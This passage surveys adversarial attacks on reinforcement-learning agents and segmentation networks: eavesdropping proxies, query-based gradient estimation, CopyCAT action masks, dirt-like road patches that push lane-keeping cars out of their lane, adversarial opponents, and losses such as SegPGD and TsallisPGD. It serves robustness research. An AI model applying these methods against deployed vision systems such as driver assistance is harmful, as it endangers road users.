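Huang and colleagues found in 2017 that perturbations computed on one Atari policy also work on others, but their attacker could train a substitute policy in the victim's game. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) considers an attacker who cannot run the environment and can learn about it only by eavesdropping on the signals between it and the agent. In the paper's example, a vehicle sends camera images over a wireless network to a server, which returns actions on a separate channel. The attacker can read and alter the images, but encryption may hide the actions or the rewards.

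The attacker trains a proxy, a network with a task related to the victim's, and computes FGSM perturbations on it. The task depends on which signals the attacker can read:

| Signals | What the proxy learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Images only | The next image |
| Images and rewards | The discounted reward still to come |
| Images and actions | The victim's next action |

Inkawhich and colleagues attacked DQN and PPO agents in four Atari games. They used only agents trained with faint random noise, because such noise alone badly hurt agents with ordinary training. A successful attack on an ordinary agent would not have shown that the pattern of the perturbation mattered.

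In every game, the proxy that predicted actions did about as much damage as a substitute policy trained in the victim's own environment. The reward predictor generally needed a larger budget. The next-image predictor was usually weaker than the action predictor, but in Breakout it roughly matched the substitute policy. Nothing in Breakout moves at random, so the main thing left to predict is the agent's own move.

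A network trained only to predict images can produce perturbations that ruin an agent's play. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that perturbations transfer when two networks rely on the same features of the input, even if their outputs are unrelated. For example, predicting the next screen of Pong and playing Pong well both require a network to follow the ball and the paddles.

An iterative version of FGSM worked little better than the single-step version, although extra steps help an attacker who has the victim's gradients. When the attacker uses a proxy instead, the extra steps probably fit the perturbation to details of the proxy that the victim doesn't share.

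An attacker who can read both actions and rewards can also choose when to strike. A second proxy predicts the next image for each possible action, the reward predictor scores those images, and the attacker strikes when the scores differ widely. This worked much better than striking at random times, but worse than using a substitute policy to choose the times.

### Querying the victim

An attacker who has a copy of the product, or access to it as an online service, can send it inputs and read the outputs. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such queries to estimate the gradient. To find how the loss L depends on pixel i, the attacker raises the pixel by a small amount δ, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

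∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + δeᵢ) − L(x − δeᵢ)] / 2δ

Here eᵢ is an image with a 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. An 84 × 84 image takes 14,112 queries. To save queries, Pan and colleagues first test a random sample of pixels, then the neighbours of those with large gradients, and so on for a set number of rounds. This works because pixels with large gradients tend to lie close together.

The table shows the results for a DQN agent in the TORCS driving simulator, with ε = 0.05.

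| Attack | Queries per frame | Reward over 500 frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 571 |
| FGSM, victim's own gradients | – | 6 |
| FGSM, gradients from a substitute policy | – | 45 |
| Estimated gradient, every pixel | 14,112 | 12 |
| Estimated gradient, 10 rounds of sampling | 1,233 | 221 |
| Estimated gradient, 40 rounds of sampling | 3,513 | 43 |

Thousands of queries per frame are too many for a moving car. Pan and colleagues therefore averaged the estimated gradients over the first 60 frames and added one fixed perturbation to all later frames. The reward fell to 27, whereas random noise of the same strength left it at 604. The attack worked almost as well when it used only the 12 frames in which the Q-values of the actions varied most (a reward of 30), but was much weaker with the 12 in which they varied least (303). With 100 rounds of sampling on the 12 best frames, the attack needed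 a total of about 71,000 queries, compared with 847,000 for testing every pixel in all 60 frames, and still reduced the reward to 29.

A fixed perturbation is less reliable on other tasks. On the HalfCheetah robot, it had no effect at ε = 0.005, but when Pan and colleagues doubled ε, it cut the return from 8,257 to 1,498. The method also assumes that the victim returns its Q-values or another graded output. If the victim returned only the chosen action, two nearly identical images would almost always produce the same action, and the estimated gradient would be zero.

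### Transfer between segmentation networks

Segmentation networks are harder to attack through a substitute. The faint perturbations of Xie and colleagues barely affected networks built on a different classifier. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. First, a segmentation network uses context, so if a perturbation disguises a motorcycle, the rider above it still helps the network label the motorcycle correctly. In support of this, attacks became more effective when Song and colleagues removed the background from the images. Second, networks of different designs rely on different parts of the same image, so a perturbation that targets the regions one network uses may miss those another uses.

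Their method, SegTrans, prevents the perturbation from depending on the whole scene:

1. Divide the image into 16 equal cells and keep one randomly placed patch in each, 32 pixels on a side. Black out the rest.
2. Repeat this with new random positions to get five partly blacked-out copies.
3. Run the substitute network on all five, and use the gradients of their losses to update the perturbation.
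4. Draw new positions and repeat, for ten iterations in all.

If δ is the perturbation, mⱼ is the j-th mask (1 where the image is kept and 0 elsewhere) and CE is the cross-entropy loss, the attacker maximises

Σⱼ CE(f((x + δ) ⊙ mⱼ), y)

where f is the substitute network and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Since the substitute sees different fragments each time, the perturbation has to do harm in many small regions without help from their surroundings.

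The table shows how many mIoU points each attack removed with DeepLabV1 as the substitute and a budget of 8/255. MI-FGSM is an iterative attack that carries momentum from one gradient step to the next, and EBAD combines several substitute networks.

| Victim and data set | Clean mIoU | PGD | MI-FGSM | EBAD | SegTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, PASCAL | 75.6 | 36.3 | 49.9 | 44.0 | 61.5 |
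| DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | 64.1 | 43.5 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 54.1 |
| PSPNet, PASCAL | 71.5 | 24.7 | 37.9 | 37.0 | 44.9 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 60.6 | 20.3 | 34.2 | 36.1 | 50.5 |

SegTrans removed an average of 8.55 points more than EBAD across the twelve combinations of victim, substitute and data set that Song and colleagues compared. It also ran about twice as fast.

Part of this lead comes from stronger perturbations. All the attacks had the same limit of eight brightness levels per pixel, but Song and colleagues' image-quality scores imply a typical change of about 7.6 levels for SegTrans and 3.3 for EBAD. MI-FGSM, at about 6.3 levels, is a fairer comparison. SegTrans beat it by an average of 9.8 points, so the blacked-out copies probably help.

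In Song and colleagues' results, the classifier underlying the substitute has a large effect on the attack, although they write that the choice of substitute has little impact. Against a DeepLabV3+ built on the 101-layer ResNet, a fully convolutional substitute removed 35.0 points when built on the small MobileNet, 62.6 on a 50-layer ResNet and 73.6 on the 101-layer ResNet.

The victim's training data seem to matter less. In *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021) trained a network to produce perturbations that hide people in street scenes. When they trained it on Cityscapes and attacked a model trained on a different set of street scenes, its success rate fell only from 96.3% to 95.4%. Both victim models had the same design, so this was an easier test than transfer between designs.

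### Masks computed in advance

Even with full access to the weights, an attacker may not have time to compute a new perturbation for every frame, depending on the attack and the network. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) measured FGSM at 0.3 milliseconds per step against a simulated walking robot, well within the 8 milliseconds available. Adding a precomputed perturbation took 0.03 milliseconds, after about nine seconds of preparation. Iterative attacks on large networks take much longer, so precomputing is more useful for them.

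The early attacks on Atari agents also needed access to the agent's memory. A DQN agent acts on a stack of four frames, and Huang and colleagues perturbed all four, three of which the agent had already stored. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, changed only the newest frame as it arrived. They watched a single episode of Space Invaders, averaged the gradients, and added the resulting mask to every frame of later episodes. With an ℓ2 budget equal to moving every pixel by one brightness level, the mask reduced an agent trained with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, to the level of random play. Doing the same to a DQN agent took about twice that budget. Masks limited in ℓ∞ norm instead didn't work.

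The same group then used masks to control an agent. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, computed one mask for each action in the game, designed to make the agent choose that action whatever is on the screen. The attacker records 10,000 frames of the victim's normal play and, for each action a, finds the mask δₐ that maximises

average of log π(a | o + δₐ, earlier frames) − α‖δₐ‖₂, with ‖δₐ‖∞ < ε

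over the recorded frames o. The first term makes the action more likely, and the second, weighted by α, keeps the mask faint. During play, a target policy chosen by the attacker decides what the victim should do next, and the attacker adds the mask for that action. A game with six actions needs only six masks.

Hussenot and colleagues wanted to show that their attack could control a victim's actions and not just lower its score, so they tried to make DQN agents copy a Rainbow agent that played better. A successful attack would raise the victim's score to Rainbow's level. In Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, the masks produced the intended action more than 99% of the time, and the victims' scores reached Rainbow's. This required an ε of at least 0.04, about ten brightness levels.

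Targeted FGSM, which computes a new perturbation for every frame, produced at most about 75% of the intended actions in Space Invaders and never reached the target's score. Masks that worked 85% of the time didn't reach it either. If errors are independent, an attacker with an 85% success rate gets ten intended actions in a row only 20% of the time, compared with 90% at a success rate of 99%. Comparing FGSM with the masks somewhat favors the masks, because FGSM takes a single gradient step while each mask is computed with many.

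The masks also worked on screens that the victim would not have reached in normal play, although the attacker had trained them only on screens from such play. Similarly, the universal perturbations of Metzen and colleagues imposed a false street scene regardless of what the photograph contained.

CopyCAT normally requires the victim's weights, but Hussenot and colleagues also tried it without them. They trained 100 masks for each action on four substitute agents, then queried the victim to find the best ones. This worked, but less well. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested universal perturbations on robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations and found that transfer varied widely. In one task, a perturbation computed on one type of policy cut another type's success rate to 1%, compared with 72% under random noise. In an easier task, a perturbation transferred between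 the same two types had almost no effect.

### Printed patches and dirty roads

An attacker who uses a printed patch does not need to alter the digital image, but the camera captures the patch from varying distances and angles and in varying light. Attackers handle this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the patch's average effect over many random shifts, rotations and brightness changes.

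In 2022, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues tested such patches against the segmentation of driving scenes, both in the real world and in the CARLA driving simulator, which they used to tailor patches to a particular scene. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) reports that EOT made the patches more robust in both settings, but that segmentation networks were harder to corrupt than classifiers or object detectors. Another survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), notes that the attack became much weaker in the real world. The networks probably resisted the patches because most pixels in a street scene have undisturbed surroundings, which a network can still use to label them correctly.

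The damage can extend beyond the patch, although Brown and colleagues had expected a segmentation network to mislabel only the patch itself. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes a patch designed entirely in simulation, then printed and attached to a real cylinder. The network had labelled the cylinder correctly before the patch was attached, but afterwards labelled it as a cube. The experiment used simple shapes, so it does not show that a patch on a billboard could hide a pedestrian several metres away.

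Pan and colleagues attacked a small Anki Vector robot with a printed patch. The robot used its camera to choose between driving forward, turning left and turning right. They tried to make it choose the action its policy rated worst, and tested the patch from 50 angles. With the patch directly in front, the attack succeeded at 55% of the angles using the victim's gradients and at 50% using queries alone. With the patch off to one side, or higher or lower, the rates ranged from 29% to 48%. They do not report how often an ordinary picture would have caused the same action, which is an important omission because the robot had only three actions.

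One wrong action rarely does harm in lane keeping because the system corrects itself at the next frame, so the error has to persist until the car has left its lane. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, designed patches for the road surface that look like dirt. The attacker cannot change the patch once it is on the road, so one pattern has to work in every frame as the car approaches. If the patch makes the car drift left, the next image shows the patch from further left, and the pattern must keep pushing the car left from there. The attacker therefore has to optimise the patch together with the path it will cause the car to take.

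In preliminary tests, Sato and colleagues made an advanced lane-keeping system leave its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 36 metres in that time, which leaves the driver little chance to notice the drift and steer back. The group later studied automated lane centring in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020).

### Changing the world instead of the observation

An attacker can also change the environment while leaving the victim's observations truthful. Pan and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent to bring the victim to a chosen state by altering physical properties, such as a robot's mass or a road's friction, by up to 10%. On the one-legged Hopper robot, this agent brought the victim far closer to the chosen state than random search did (a distance of 0.0017, compared with 1.89). In the driving simulator, it did only slightly better than random search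 (22.75, compared with 25.02).

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) let the attacker control another player. The victims were simulated humanoid robots trained by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Each robot observes the positions of its opponent's joints.

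As in the SA-MDP, the victim's policy is fixed and the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, but the attacker now acts by moving its own body instead of falsifying the victim's observations. Gleave and colleagues trained the attacker with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and rewarded it only for winning. Training required many games against the victim but no access to its weights.

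The resulting blocker never stands up. It falls to the ground and lies in a contorted position, and the runner often falls over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues tested the same blockers against a runner whose observation of the opponent they had frozen at a typical starting position:

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that cannot see it |
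|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | about 1% |

When the runner cannot see its opponent, it does worse against a normal blocker but almost never loses to the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker therefore wins by affecting what the runner sees, not by physically blocking it. Unusual behavior alone does not explain this, since a blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

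The method was less successful in sumo, where a robot that falls over loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. The attack did even worse when both players had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker has less influence when the victim observes fewer of the attacker's joint positions (15 values for the four-legged robot, 24 for the humanoid). But a four-legged robot is also much harder to topple, so either difference could explain the result.

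Physics and the rules of the game limit an adversarial opponent, whereas a budget ε limits a norm-bounded perturbation. The victim's observations are also accurate, so a better camera or a check for tampered images would not help. The opponent really is lying on the ground, and a person watching would see that something odd was happening. In both kinds of attack, the attacker searches for inputs that exploit one trained network, and random changes of the same kind do far less damage. A competent policy could cope with the adversarial blocker, just as a person can still read a perturbed digit.

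The two kinds of attack also pose a similar problem for defenders. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversarial blocker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. When trained against only this blocker, the runner lost its skill against the normal one. When trained against both, it kept most of that skill, though the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. They then trained new attackers against the improved runners. These won at least as often as the first had, but by a different method, tripping the runner while lying on the ground. Gleave and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign, because the runner no longer fell over just from seeing its opponent.

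Similar attacks work on programs far stronger than any human player. In 2022, a group that included Gleave trained an adversary that beat the Go program KataGo in more than 97% of games, although the adversary loses to human amateurs. Its most effective strategy is to lead KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then capture the ring. Strong human players learned to use this strategy without a computer's help. In 2024, researchers tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the weakness, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring strategy.

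## 2018 to 2026: why segmentation networks looked robust, and the attacks that showed otherwise

Although the attacks of 2017 could ruin a segmentation network's output, researchers came to believe that these networks resist attack better than classifiers do. Perturbations computed on one network often did little harm to another, and networks often kept much of their accuracy even when attacked with their own gradients. Researchers later found ways to make perturbations transfer. They also found that most of the remaining resistance was due to weak attacks, which ran for too few steps and focused too much on pixels that were already misclassified.

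### The evidence for robust networks

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, compared eight segmentation designs on PASCAL and Cityscapes, attacking them with single-step and iterative versions of FGSM at budgets from a quarter of a brightness level to 32 levels. Networks built on ResNet kept more of their mIoU than networks built on VGG. On PASCAL, a version of DeepLab v2 that processes each image at three sizes usually did best. Arnab and colleagues described such networks as inherently robust and recommended DeepLab v2 for safety-critical uses.

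DeepLab v2 runs on the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and keeps the most confident prediction for each pixel. An iterative attack computed at half size cut the half-size network's mIoU to 18% of its clean value but did not harm the full-size network. An attacker who knows the design can compute the perturbation on all three sizes together, and this attack left the combined network with 21.5% of its clean mIoU, slightly more than the 15.5% that the full-size network kept under its own attack.

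These experiments compare segmentation networks with each other, not with classifiers. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless traces the mistaken belief to early studies of this kind, in which segmentation networks kept respectable scores under attack. For example, an iterative attack limited to changes of one brightness level lowered PSPNet's mIoU on PASCAL from 75.9% to 51.1%.

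That attack took very few steps. Arnab and colleagues followed a rule from work on classifiers that moves each pixel by one level per step and sets the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, rounded up. For ε = 1, this gives two steps. The first uses the whole budget, and the second can only leave a pixel where it is or return it to its original value. For eight of the nine networks tested on PASCAL, this attack did less damage than plain FGSM with the same budget. Even at ε = 8, the rule allows only ten steps.

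Matyasko and colleagues later attacked another PSPNet on PASCAL with the same budget of one level and the same loss, but used 300 steps and a better way of choosing the step size. The mIoU fell from 85.9% to 7.3%, and to 0.1% when they also replaced the loss. The two PSPNets differ in size and training, so the comparison with the 2017 figure is rough, but it suggests that most of the apparent resistance came from the attack being too short, and much of the rest from the loss.

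Arnab and colleagues had already found two cases in which a weak attack made a network look safe. In one, they recompressed the image as a JPEG before passing it to the network. At ε = 8, an attack that ignored this step left DeepLab v2 with an mIoU of 47.7%, compared with 15.5% without recompression. An attack that averaged the gradient over random JPEG settings lowered the mIoU to 19.7%.

The other case involved a conditional random field, a final processing stage that encourages similar neighbouring pixels to take the same label. Networks with this stage resisted untargeted attacks better, but stronger smoothing did not help. The stage raised the network's average confidence from 95.2% to 99.1%, which weakened the gradient that the attacker relied on. Perturbations computed on the network without the stage did more damage to the full network than those computed on the full network. This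 is an example of gradient masking, in which a model resists an attack because its gradient is of little use for finding harmful perturbations, although they exist and other methods can find them.

### Pixels that are already wrong

An untargeted attack usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss summed over all pixels. Each pixel's loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the pixel's true class. Its gradient has size 1 − p, as in the targeted attacks of 2017, except that p there was the probability of the target class.

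Suppose a network assigns each pixel to one of two classes and an attack is partway through. One pixel is already misclassified, with a probability of only 0.001 for its true class. Another is still classified correctly, with a probability of 0.9. The misclassified pixel contributes 0.999 to the attacker's gradient, and the correct one contributes 0.1.

If the two pixels need opposite changes to the same input value, the attacker chooses the one that makes the lost pixel even more wrong. This gains nothing and makes the correct pixel harder to change. A single lost pixel can outweigh nine correct ones. The total loss also becomes misleading, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Lowering the probability of the lost pixel's true class from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises that pixel's loss from 6.9 to 9.2 without changing any label.

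Cross-entropy is a training loss, so it should make a network learn most from its worst mistakes. It also works well for attacking classifiers, because an image has only one label and the attack succeeds once that label is wrong. In an untargeted attack on segmentation, a pixel's influence on the attack grows as its prediction becomes more wrong, while in a targeted attack it shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the false label.

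### Reweighting the pixels during the attack

In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found that most of the loss during a PGD attack came from misclassified pixels. PGD can still succeed, but it needs many steps. On PASCAL, a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT, an early defence, had an mIoU of 28.5% after ten steps of PGD, 19.0% after 20 and 10.5% after 100. A ten-step test would therefore have made the network look nearly three times as robust as a 100-step test.

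Their attack, SegPGD, gives the two groups different weights:

L = (1 − λ) · (loss over correct pixels) + λ · (loss over wrong pixels), with λ = (t − 1)/2T

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. At the first step λ is zero, so only correct pixels count. Halfway through, the correct pixels have three times the weight of the wrong ones, and by the end the weights are nearly equal.

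SegPGD, the attack by Gu and colleagues, brings misclassified pixels back into the gradient calculation because leaving them out throughout works less well. Once a pixel no longer affects the gradient, later changes to the image can accidentally restore its correct label. DAG, the 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues, leaves out misclassified pixels at every step, and SegPGD did more damage than DAG with the same amount of computation.

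The schedule only partly solves the problem. In the two-pixel example, the lost pixel outweighs the correct one again once λ exceeds 0.09, which happens after about 18% of the steps. SegPGD's advantage over PGD also varies. Gu and colleagues ran 100-step attacks on two PSPNets adversarially trained on PASCAL. SegPGD lowered the mIoU of the network trained with three-step PGD to 9.7%, compared with 13.9% for PGD. For the network trained with seven-step PGD, the figures were 16.2% and 17.0%.

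Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) objected in *CosPGD* to SegPGD's sharp division between correctly and incorrectly classified pixels. With two classes, a pixel whose true class has a probability of 0.51 starts with full weight in SegPGD and one at 0.49 starts with none, although the network's outputs for them are almost identical. The division also makes no sense for tasks such as estimating motion between video frames, where each pixel's output is a continuous value that can be more or less accurate.

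CosPGD therefore multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the network's list of class probabilities and a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. This weight equals p, the probability of the true class, divided by the Euclidean length of the probability list, so it falls smoothly towards zero as the pixel becomes more wrong. In the example, the lost pixel has a weight of about 0.001 and the correct one 0.994. For a targeted attack, the weight is one minus the similarity, which concentrates the attack on pixels that are still far from the target.

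### Losses that lose interest in wrong pixels

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, looked for losses that would balance the pixels without a schedule. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the network's probabilities P with the correct label Y by measuring how far each is from their average M:

D_JS = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Y ‖ M), with M = (P + Y)/2

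Unlike cross-entropy, this divergence has an upper limit, and its gradient goes to zero as p goes to zero. A pixel therefore loses influence automatically once the network misclassifies it with high confidence.

Masked cross-entropy is a simpler loss that applies ordinary cross-entropy to pixels the network still labels correctly and ignores the rest. It resembles DAG's rule and the 75% confidence cut-off of Metzen and colleagues. As Gu and colleagues had warned, misclassified pixels can return to the correct label once the mask excludes them, so the attack can alternate between the same pixels.

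The table shows the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the true-class scores in the two-pixel example. Only the ratio within a row matters, because PGD uses just the sign of the total gradient. The values in the CosPGD row are calculated with the weight fixed during each step.

| Loss | Lost pixel (p = 0.001) | Correct pixel (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0 | 0.1 |
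| SegPGD, near the end | about 0.5 | about 0.05 |
| CosPGD | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.003 | 0.034 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.1 |

Croce and colleagues suggest that the best loss depends on the budget. With a small budget, many misclassified pixels could easily become correct again, so the loss should still give them some weight. With a large budget, most misclassified pixels are unlikely to become correct again, and the attacker can ignore them. The results on a PASCAL network trained to resist attacks fit this explanation. At 4/255, the Jensen–Shannon attack was slightly stronger, leaving a pixel accuracy of 88.7% compared with 89.2% for the masked attack. At 12/255, the masked attack was clearly stronger, leaving 31.5% compared with 38.6%.

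### Attacking mIoU one image at a time

An attacker who wants to lower mIoU has a further problem. Evaluators usually compute the IoU of each class over all the test images together, so the effect of changing one pixel depends on the labels in every other image. Croce and colleagues solved this with an inequality. For a class s, let TPₛ count the pixels correctly given the class, FPₛ those wrongly given it and FNₛ those missed. Then

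IoUₛ = TPₛ / (TPₛ + FPₛ + FNₛ) ≤ TPₛ / (TPₛ + FNₛ) = TPₛ / Nₛ

where Nₛ is the total number of pixels in the class. Leaving out FPₛ can only make the fraction larger. The right-hand side is the accuracy for that class, so averaging over the K classes gives

mIoU ≤ (1/K) Σₛ TPₛ / Nₛ

The mean class accuracy on the right is a sum over pixels, in which each correctly labelled pixel of class s adds 1/(K·Nₛ), whichever image it belongs to. The attacker can therefore lower the sum one image at a time. Croce and colleagues do this by dividing each pixel's masked loss by the size of its class, estimated from the training images.

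In the earlier example of 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, this gives a pedestrian pixel nine times the weight of a road pixel. That attack, which made the network label everything as road, lowered mean class accuracy from 94.4% to 50% and mIoU from 89.8% to 45%. The bound does not count pixels wrongly added to a class, so lowering it is not always the quickest way to lower mIoU. But if the bound reaches zero, mIoU must be zero too.

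### Three attacks combined

Croce and colleagues combined the Jensen–Shannon, masked and class-balanced masked attacks into the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), which runs each attack for 300 steps and keeps the most damaging results. For pixel accuracy, it picks the result with the lowest accuracy on each image. For mIoU, it starts with the results of the best single attack, then goes through the images in random order and switches to another attack's result wherever this lowers the overall mIoU. Five to ten passes through the images are usually enough.

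They also changed how the attack searches, because it sometimes got stuck regardless of the loss, even though a larger budget would have brought the accuracy to zero. SEA therefore runs its first 90 steps at twice the permitted budget and the next 90 at 1.5 times. It then clips the perturbation to the permitted size and runs the last 120 steps at that budget. APGD, a variant of PGD, adjusts the step size automatically. In almost every test, this procedure did more damage than 300 steps at a constant budget or three separate runs of 100 steps.

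The table gives the pixel accuracy and mIoU (in %) of a normally trained PASCAL network, which scores 93.4 and 77.2 on clean images.

| Attack | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 76.6 / 48.0 | 46.9 / 24.0 | 17.2 / 8.1 |
| SegPGD | 74.0 / 43.7 | 43.0 / 18.6 | 12.9 / 4.2 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 72.4 / 41.9 | 36.7 / 16.3 | 8.2 / 3.4 |
| Masked | 71.2 / 39.6 | 33.2 / 13.0 | 5.9 / 1.6 |
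| Masked, class-balanced | 76.6 / 40.3 | 37.9 / 10.1 | 6.9 / 0.8 |
| SEA | 70.0 / 36.9 | 31.1 / 8.6 | 4.9 / 0.6 |

SEA takes 900 steps, three times as many as any of the others, so some of its advantage comes from extra computation. But the masked attack alone, with the same 300 steps as SegPGD, cut accuracy at 1/255 to 5.9%. The class-balanced version was weaker on accuracy and stronger on mIoU at the two larger budgets, as expected from its design. Changing each pixel by one brightness level was enough to make this network mislabel 95% of the pixels, which is strong evidence against the idea that segmentation protects an ordinary network.

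The choice of attack method matters more on networks trained to resist attacks. Croce and colleagues compared their attacks with Rony and colleagues' attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that mislabels 99% of an image's pixels. The two approaches performed similarly on the ordinary network. On a resistant network, with a budget of 32/255, the masked attack reached the 99% target on all 160 test images, while Rony and colleagues' attack failed on 77% of them.

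### Choosing which pixels to push

Each of these losses has a fixed preference for certain pixels, apart from SegPGD's, which changes on a schedule. Matyasko and colleagues made the preference adjustable. Their attack, TsallisPGD, replaces cross-entropy with the Tsallis cross-entropy:

L_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary −log p. The new loss's derivative with respect to p is −p^(−q), which is the ordinary derivative, −1/p, times p^(1−q). The new loss therefore multiplies each pixel's usual gradient by p^(1−q). For q below 1, this weight is small when p is small, so pixels that are confidently wrong have little influence.

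With q = 0, the loss is 1 − p, the total probability that the network gives to the wrong classes. In the two-pixel example, the lost pixel's influence is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001, and the correct pixel's is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The correct pixel has about 90 times as much influence as the lost one, whereas under cross-entropy it had about a tenth as much.

In general, the gradient with respect to the true-class score has size p^(1−q)(1 − p). The first factor favours pixels that the network labels correctly with confidence, and the second favours pixels that it does not. Taking the logarithm and setting the derivative to zero gives the probability at which the product peaks:

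p* = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

The peak is at 0.75 for q = −2, at 0.5 for q = 0 and at 1/3 for q = 0.5. As q approaches 1, the peak moves to zero, so ordinary cross-entropy (q = 1) gives the most weight to the most badly misclassified pixels.

No single value of q was best everywhere. On a PASCAL network trained to resist attacks, the values that lowered pixel accuracy most were 0.5 at a budget of 4/255, 0 at 8/255 and −1 at 12/255. A resistant network on ADE20K, a more varied set of scenes with 150 classes, gave the same three values. The best q fell as the budget grew, likely because a larger budget lets the attacker overturn more confident predictions, which makes them worth targeting. Cityscapes did not follow this pattern, and the best q for accuracy often differed from the best q for mIoU. At 12/255 on PASCAL, q = −1 reduced accuracy to 31.5%, while ordinary cross-entropy reduced it only to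 52.4%.

TsallisPGD therefore raises q in equal steps from −2 at the start of the attack to 1 at the end. It first targets pixels that the network labels correctly with fair confidence, then moves towards less certain ones, and finishes with ordinary cross-entropy. In the two-pixel example, the lost pixel outweighs the correct one only when q exceeds 0.66, which is the last 11% of the steps, compared with more than four fifths of the attack for SegPGD. Matyasko and colleagues chose this schedule from six candidates using separate validation images and kept it unchanged in every test.

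They compared six losses on seven networks from Cityscapes, PASCAL and ADE20K, with three budgets for each network. Every attack ran for 300 steps, with the same automatic step size and shrinking budget as in SEA. The table gives the pixel accuracy (in %) in five of the 21 settings, and each attack's average rank over all 21 (1 is best). "Resistant" networks were adversarially trained.

| Network and budget | Cross-entropy | SegPGD | CosPGD | Jensen–Shannon | Masked | TsallisPGD |
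|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, ordinary PSPNet, 0.25/255 | 22.1 | 14.1 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| PASCAL, ordinary PSPNet, 0.5/255 | 23.1 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| PASCAL, resistant UPerNet, 12/255 | 53.1 | 35.9 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| ADE20K, resistant UPerNet, 12/255 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| ADE20K, resistant Segmenter, 12/255 | 19.8 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 10.7 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
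| Average rank, accuracy | 5.95 | 4.05 | 2.81 | 3.71 | 2.43 | 1.38 |
| Average rank, mIoU | 5.86 | 3.52 | 2.57 | 3.86 | 2.76 | 1.57 |

TsallisPGD was the strongest single attack overall, but often by less than a percentage point. Its lead looks larger in the ranks because they treat a 0.1-point difference the same as a 10-point difference. Ordinary cross-entropy was consistently much weaker than the other attacks. The comparison also leaves out the class-balanced attack and SEA as a whole. On the resistant PASCAL network at 12/255, SEA's three runs had reduced accuracy to 28.1% and mIoU to 5.5%, compared with 30.7% and 9.7% for TsallisPGD.

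The shared procedure also helps explain SEA's original lead. Croce and colleagues had run SegPGD and CosPGD with a fixed step size and a constant budget, and at 12/255 the same type of network kept 45.3% accuracy under SegPGD and 56.6% under CosPGD. With the better procedure, those figures fell to 35.9% and 34.6%. The masked attack had already used that procedure, so its figure stayed at 31.5%. The search procedure therefore accounts for more than half of SEA's 17-point lead over SegPGD in that test. The drop for CosPGD may also have another cause, since Croce and colleagues had no access to its code and computed its weights slightly differently.

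### Reading a robustness figure

A better attack could still lower a robustness figure, by an amount that depends on the network and the budget. Comparing different attacks gives some indication of how much. The table shows the pixel accuracy (in %) of the resistant PASCAL network, which scores 92.7 on clean images. The last column gives the worst result from several Tsallis attacks, each with a fixed q.

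| Budget | Cross-entropy | Masked | SEA | Tsallis attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 89.0 | 89.2 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| 8/255 | 77.2 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| 12/255 | 53.1 | 31.5 | 28.1 | 27.2 |

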